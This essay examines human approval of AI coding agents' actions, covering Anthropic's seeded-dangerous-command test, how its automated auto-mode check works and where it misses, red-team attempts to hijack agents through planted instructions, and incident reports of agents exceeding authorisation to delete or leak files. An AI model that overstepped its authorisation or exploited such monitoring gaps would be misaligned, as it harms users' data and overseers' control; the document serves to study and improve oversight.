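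Green's proposal is hard to apply to a private lender, because no public body votes on the lender's software. But the lender can still meet its demand for evidence by running the tests on old files and publishing the detection rate before relying on reviewers to make its refusals acceptable. If its reviewers catch 62% of errors, applicants and regulators can judge whether that is enough. A rate of 10% would show the lender, before it refuses anyone, that it needs a better model, more reviewers or a different account of who decides.

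## Approving the actions of AI agents

Seeded errors can also test people who supervise AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or command line. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic published the results of a test in which 910 of 1,053 people approved a dangerous command. It then changed its coding agent so that, by default, most actions no longer need a person's approval.

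### One prompt per command

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes a coding agent's work as a loop. The model proposes a command, a file edit or a request to another service. The software around the model carries out the proposal and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. A permission prompt interrupts this loop before the proposal takes effect. It shows the user the proposal and waits for an answer, so nothing happens while the user is away.

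Approving an AI agent's actions means affirmatively approving every step rather than the finished work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to reorganise the code that logs users in, a request that can trigger dozens of prompts. In April 2026, 15 of the 21 agent systems examined in the paper asked for approval in this way.

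The number of approval prompts depends on how many steps the agent takes, regardless of how many matter. A loan reviewer signs once per applicant. If the reviewer also had to approve opening the file, reading each bank statement and adding up the income, 600 refusals would need thousands of approvals for the same number of lending decisions.

Reviewing is also the loan reviewer's whole job, whereas a developer approves an agent's commands while working on something else. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to judge whether each step is accurate, safe and appropriate while pursuing their own goal.

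### Anthropic's test

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares these requests with "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions instead.

A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

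The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands were stopped by both, by only one, or by neither.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked the command | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed the command | 6 | 110 | 116 |
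| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The second row shows how much the prompts would add as a backstop to the check. The testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, or about 5%. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed the same. Even at the start, they refused a smaller share than the 20% Turan had assumed for an exhausted reviewer. Fatigue therefore explains only part of the result, and shorter sessions would not have fixed the rest.

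Fatigue may not fully explain the fall from 17% to 5% either. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose the moment for the dangerous command. If testers who clicked quickly had been through more prompts by then, the later group would have contained more careless people from the start.

### What users approve and what they reject

Anthropic's usage data support the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

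Like a low override rate, the 97% alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are probably safe. Users' settings are stronger evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about commands.

The 39% shows that many people read plans and respond to what they read. A plan is written in ordinary language, it arrives before the agent has done much work, and the user knows what it was supposed to achieve. The figure doesn't prove that people are good at finding dangerous plans. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their minds.

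### The new default

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team subscriptions started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version extended this default to every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps.

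Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, explains how the check works. Actions with little potential for harm go ahead without review. A fast filter screens the rest, and a slower review examines whatever it flags as suspicious. The check sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

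An action now proceeds unless the check blocks it. The user approves passively, through a default, and has no veto window because the action runs as soon as the check allows it. A user who is watching can still interrupt the agent. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, Claude Code has moved from level 5, where the computer acts if the person approves, to about level 7, where it acts and then tells the person.

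### Does the test justify the change?

With 1,053 testers, the 95% confidence interval for the human detection rate runs from about 12% to 16%, so the rate is too low to be a fluke. But the test was artificial and could have made people look worse than they are, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted the wrong files. A developer who has spent a year on a database might react differently to a command that would erase it.

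Other features of the test should have helped the testers. They knew they were being evaluated, and the dangerous command was obvious to anyone who read it, unlike many real mistakes. An employee with a deadline may well read less carefully than a tester paid by the session.

The test also counted only failures to block harmful commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the check or the testers refused in the study. Its earlier post reports that the check had a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

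In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. A user who asks an agent to tidy up some proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user could have said better than any model whether they had authorised the action.

Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it sells the product, and it reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Its other evidence is suggestive but weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

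The company also paid outside firms to attack the system. After a first round of attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, Anthropic strengthened the check, and the share of artificial attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models through planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. But even without permission checks, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of that protection came from the models themselves.

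In a response titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't lead to safe behaviour. Willison notes that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and wants more independent confirmation of the results on planted instructions.

Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones customers rely on, despite having just reported a human detection rate of 13.6%. The two positions are compatible if the advice concerns someone who reads a few important changes closely, while the test concerned people clicking through a long series of routine prompts. The earlier post acknowledges that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The study therefore supports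 replacing habitual clicking with an automated check, but it can't show that the check is better than careful review because it had no group of careful reviewers.

### Independent tests

Other researchers have found that the check's performance depends heavily on the task. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version on 128 ambiguous requests, where the user's aim was clear but the exact target, scope or level of risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and the check blocked about a third of the acceptable actions it assessed. The researchers don't think this contradicts Anthropic's much lower miss rate, because they chose hard cases on purpose. But vague requests are common, and Anthropic has since updated the check, so neither miss rate reliably shows how often it fails today.

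Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, compared automated approval systems on 682 programming tasks that could cause harm if an agent carried them out carelessly. Without any approval, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% under auto mode. This was a modest improvement, but the best result among the six existing systems. The researchers ran the agent and the check on models from two other companies, so the result tests the design of auto mode rather than the product Anthropic sells.

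They attribute many of the failures to missing information. The same command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, so its text alone doesn't show what it will delete. Their own system first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, then shows an AI approver what changed. With this system, 6.7% of the tasks ended in harm.

In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues paired harmful tasks with harmless ones that had the same request and command. An AI approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks when it saw only the conversation, but 1.0% when it also saw the command's effects. The rate of harm on the harmful tasks also fell, from 17.6% to 7.8%. The experiment did not include human reviewers, but they would face the same difficulty with a prompt that shows only the command.

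*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) did test people, and they did much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan asked 113 Americans who don't work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions in plain language, seven of which went beyond the day's task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

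| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the person | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. Both figures are about four times the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, so that number is not a fixed limit on human attention. Yan's participants read descriptions of consequences instead of computer commands and had only 18 decisions to make, more than a third of which involved an unrequested action. However, many of those actions were matters of taste, and some participants may have wanted the travel insurance.

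In the second arrangement, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the person, and people approved 46% of them. If the model had instead blocked every action it referred, none of the seven would have gone through, but it would also have blocked three actions that the task required.

The third row gives no reason to think that fewer prompts alone make people more careful. People who set their own rules saw fewer prompts than those asked to approve every action, yet they blocked fewer of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and when prompted later they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Yan added some participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

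### Reports from developers

Developers tend to describe themselves as more attentive than the experiments suggest. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 70% said they paid close attention to permissions. When asked about the requests themselves, 48% said they read them carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

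They reported paying selective attention, which is encouraging. Three quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. They also cared whether an action fitted the task and whether they could undo it. These are self-reports, though, and Anthropic's testers might have given similar answers before they approved the dangerous command.

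Salerno and colleagues warn software makers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. Someone who has clicked "allow" 30 times may be tired or running late, and a system that learns from those clicks would turn a lapse in attention into a permanent rule. They also recommend distinguishing refusal of one action from refusal of a whole approach. A user who denies access to a password file may want the agent to ask for another file, or to give up on anything that needs the password.

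*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge what the command would do. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage was at least partly permanent.

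The reports can't show how often approval works, because people don't file complaints about deletions they prevented. In the reports, approval fails either because people stop reviewing or because the line of code they review doesn't reveal its consequences. More prompts would make the first problem worse and wouldn't fix the second.

### Fewer approvals, in better places

The evidence supports asking people for approval less often, and only for plans and irreversible steps. Suppose the lender has an agent move its customer records to a new database, which takes 80 commands. An engineer with half an hour for approvals could spend about 22 seconds on each command, or ten minutes on each of three decisions.

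| Step | Control |
|---|---|
| The plan: copy the records, test the copy, switch over, delete the old database | The engineer approves it before work begins |
| Commands that affect only the copy | An automated check reviews them, and the engineer can discard the copy |
| Switching customers to the new database | The engineer approves after seeing the test results |
| Deleting the old database | The engineer approves after comparing the number of records in each |
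| Sending records to an outside service | The system never allows it |

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. Fixed rules block the most dangerous actions and allow the harmless ones, and a person decides the rest. The criteria are reversibility and potential damage. The lines are hard to draw because treating too many actions as dangerous brings the prompts back, while treating too few as dangerous lets a deletion go ahead without the engineer seeing it.

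*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later command. Even if the lender's plan is sound, the agent could still delete the wrong database. The paper also notes that if an agent asks only after an irreversible action, it is notifying the user of the action, not giving them control over it. The agent therefore needs to ask the engineer for a second decision immediately before the deletion, with the database's name and record counts on the screen. If the engineer doesn't answer, the deletion should wait.

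Users can review an agent's reversible actions after it finishes. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts or discards them. It asks for approval beforehand only when access can't be undone, such as reading a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. When Wu and colleagues tested this system, they relied on the agent to notice and reverse its own mistakes. Harm occurred in 21.2% of tasks, slightly more than with no approval at all, partly because nobody can recall a password once an agent has sent it. A person or another independent reviewer therefore needs to do the final review, and the system has to ask about irreversible steps before the agent takes them.

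None of these studies planted errors in plans to measure how many of them people would find. The 39% rejection rate is the best evidence that people engage with plans, but it measures how often they disagree with a plan, not how often they notice errors. An organisation that adopts this design should test it the way the lender tests its reviewers, for instance by occasionally presenting a deliberately flawed plan, such as one that deletes the old database before testing the copy.

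Wang and colleagues argue that people will remain necessary however good the models become, because some of the information needed to judge an action is missing from the user's request. They also argue from the fact that no system they examined in April left the decision to a model alone. Anthropic's new default weakens that second argument. The first still holds, and it is also a reason to ask people what they want rather than whether a command looks dangerous.

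### When the agent decides about a person

The agent actions discussed so far affect files and databases. An agent that handles loan applications may also send refusals. A refusal is a significant decision about a person, and the design that works well for database actions does not satisfy the law for such decisions.

An automated check does not count as human involvement, however accurate it is. Suppose a second model examined every proposed refusal and caught 89% of the wrong ones, the figure from Anthropic's test. Of the lender's 18 wrong refusals a day, only 2 would go out, compared with 9 when 13 careful people review every file. The refusals would still be solely automated, because no person would have had a real influence on the decision, which is the legal test.

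Applicants might reasonably prefer the more accurate arrangement. The lender could cite that accuracy as a reason to automate its refusals openly, with human intervention on request. In the EU it would still need one of the exceptions in Article 22, and in the UK it would have to provide the required safeguards. The check would not justify telling applicants that a person had decided.

Auto mode would not perform the check in this example, because it is designed to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or outside what the user authorised. An employee who tells the agent to send refusals has authorised it to send this one, so auto mode could let the agent send the letter without checking whether it had overlooked a payslip.

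Approving the plan doesn't help either. An employee who approves "assess today's applications and send the refusals" may understand the plan perfectly, but has authorised 600 decisions without assessing any applicant's income. One approval can sensibly cover the 80 database commands because they serve a single decision. But each refusal is a separate decision about a different person, so the lender needs someone to review each one if it wants to say that people decide.

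### The ICO's expectations

The ICO addressed this problem when it opened a call for evidence on AI agents on 8 October 2026. The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) summarises the regulator's current expectations. These may change, because the responses to the call, which closed on 20 November, will feed into future guidance and the statutory code on automated decisions.

The ICO wants organisations to assess the whole workflow, because an agent can make a series of small decisions that together have a significant effect on someone. A person's input at one point in the series is not necessarily meaningful involvement. Suppose the lender's agent collects an applicant's bank data, estimates their income, calculates a score and drafts a refusal. An employee who only confirms that the agent has found the right bank account has not taken part in the decision to refuse.

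The ICO expects much the same of the reviewer as it does in its draft guidance on automated decisions. It also wants people involved at "critical moments", and wants organisations to keep logs so they can reconstruct what happened if an agent behaves unexpectedly. In January, it had already recommended the usual safeguards, including human intervention, for agents that make significant decisions, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*.

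Organisations should deliberately choose how much freedom an agent has and set approval thresholds that match the risk of what it can do with personal data. The ICO's director of technology regulation said that "the fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO mentions human approval for high-risk actions as one of several emerging controls, along with limits on the tools and data an agent can reach. It also suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions.

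The ICO suggests using notifications, prompts and approval steps during an agent's work to keep people informed about how the agent uses their data, and accepts that these may add friction. This could backfire if organisations respond with a prompt at every step, because they would recreate the conditions in which Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command. A lender could instead log the routine steps, let the applicant see the log on request, and interrupt people only when they have something to decide. For example, the applicant might confirm which accounts the agent may read, and a reviewer would then receive the draft refusal with the whole file.
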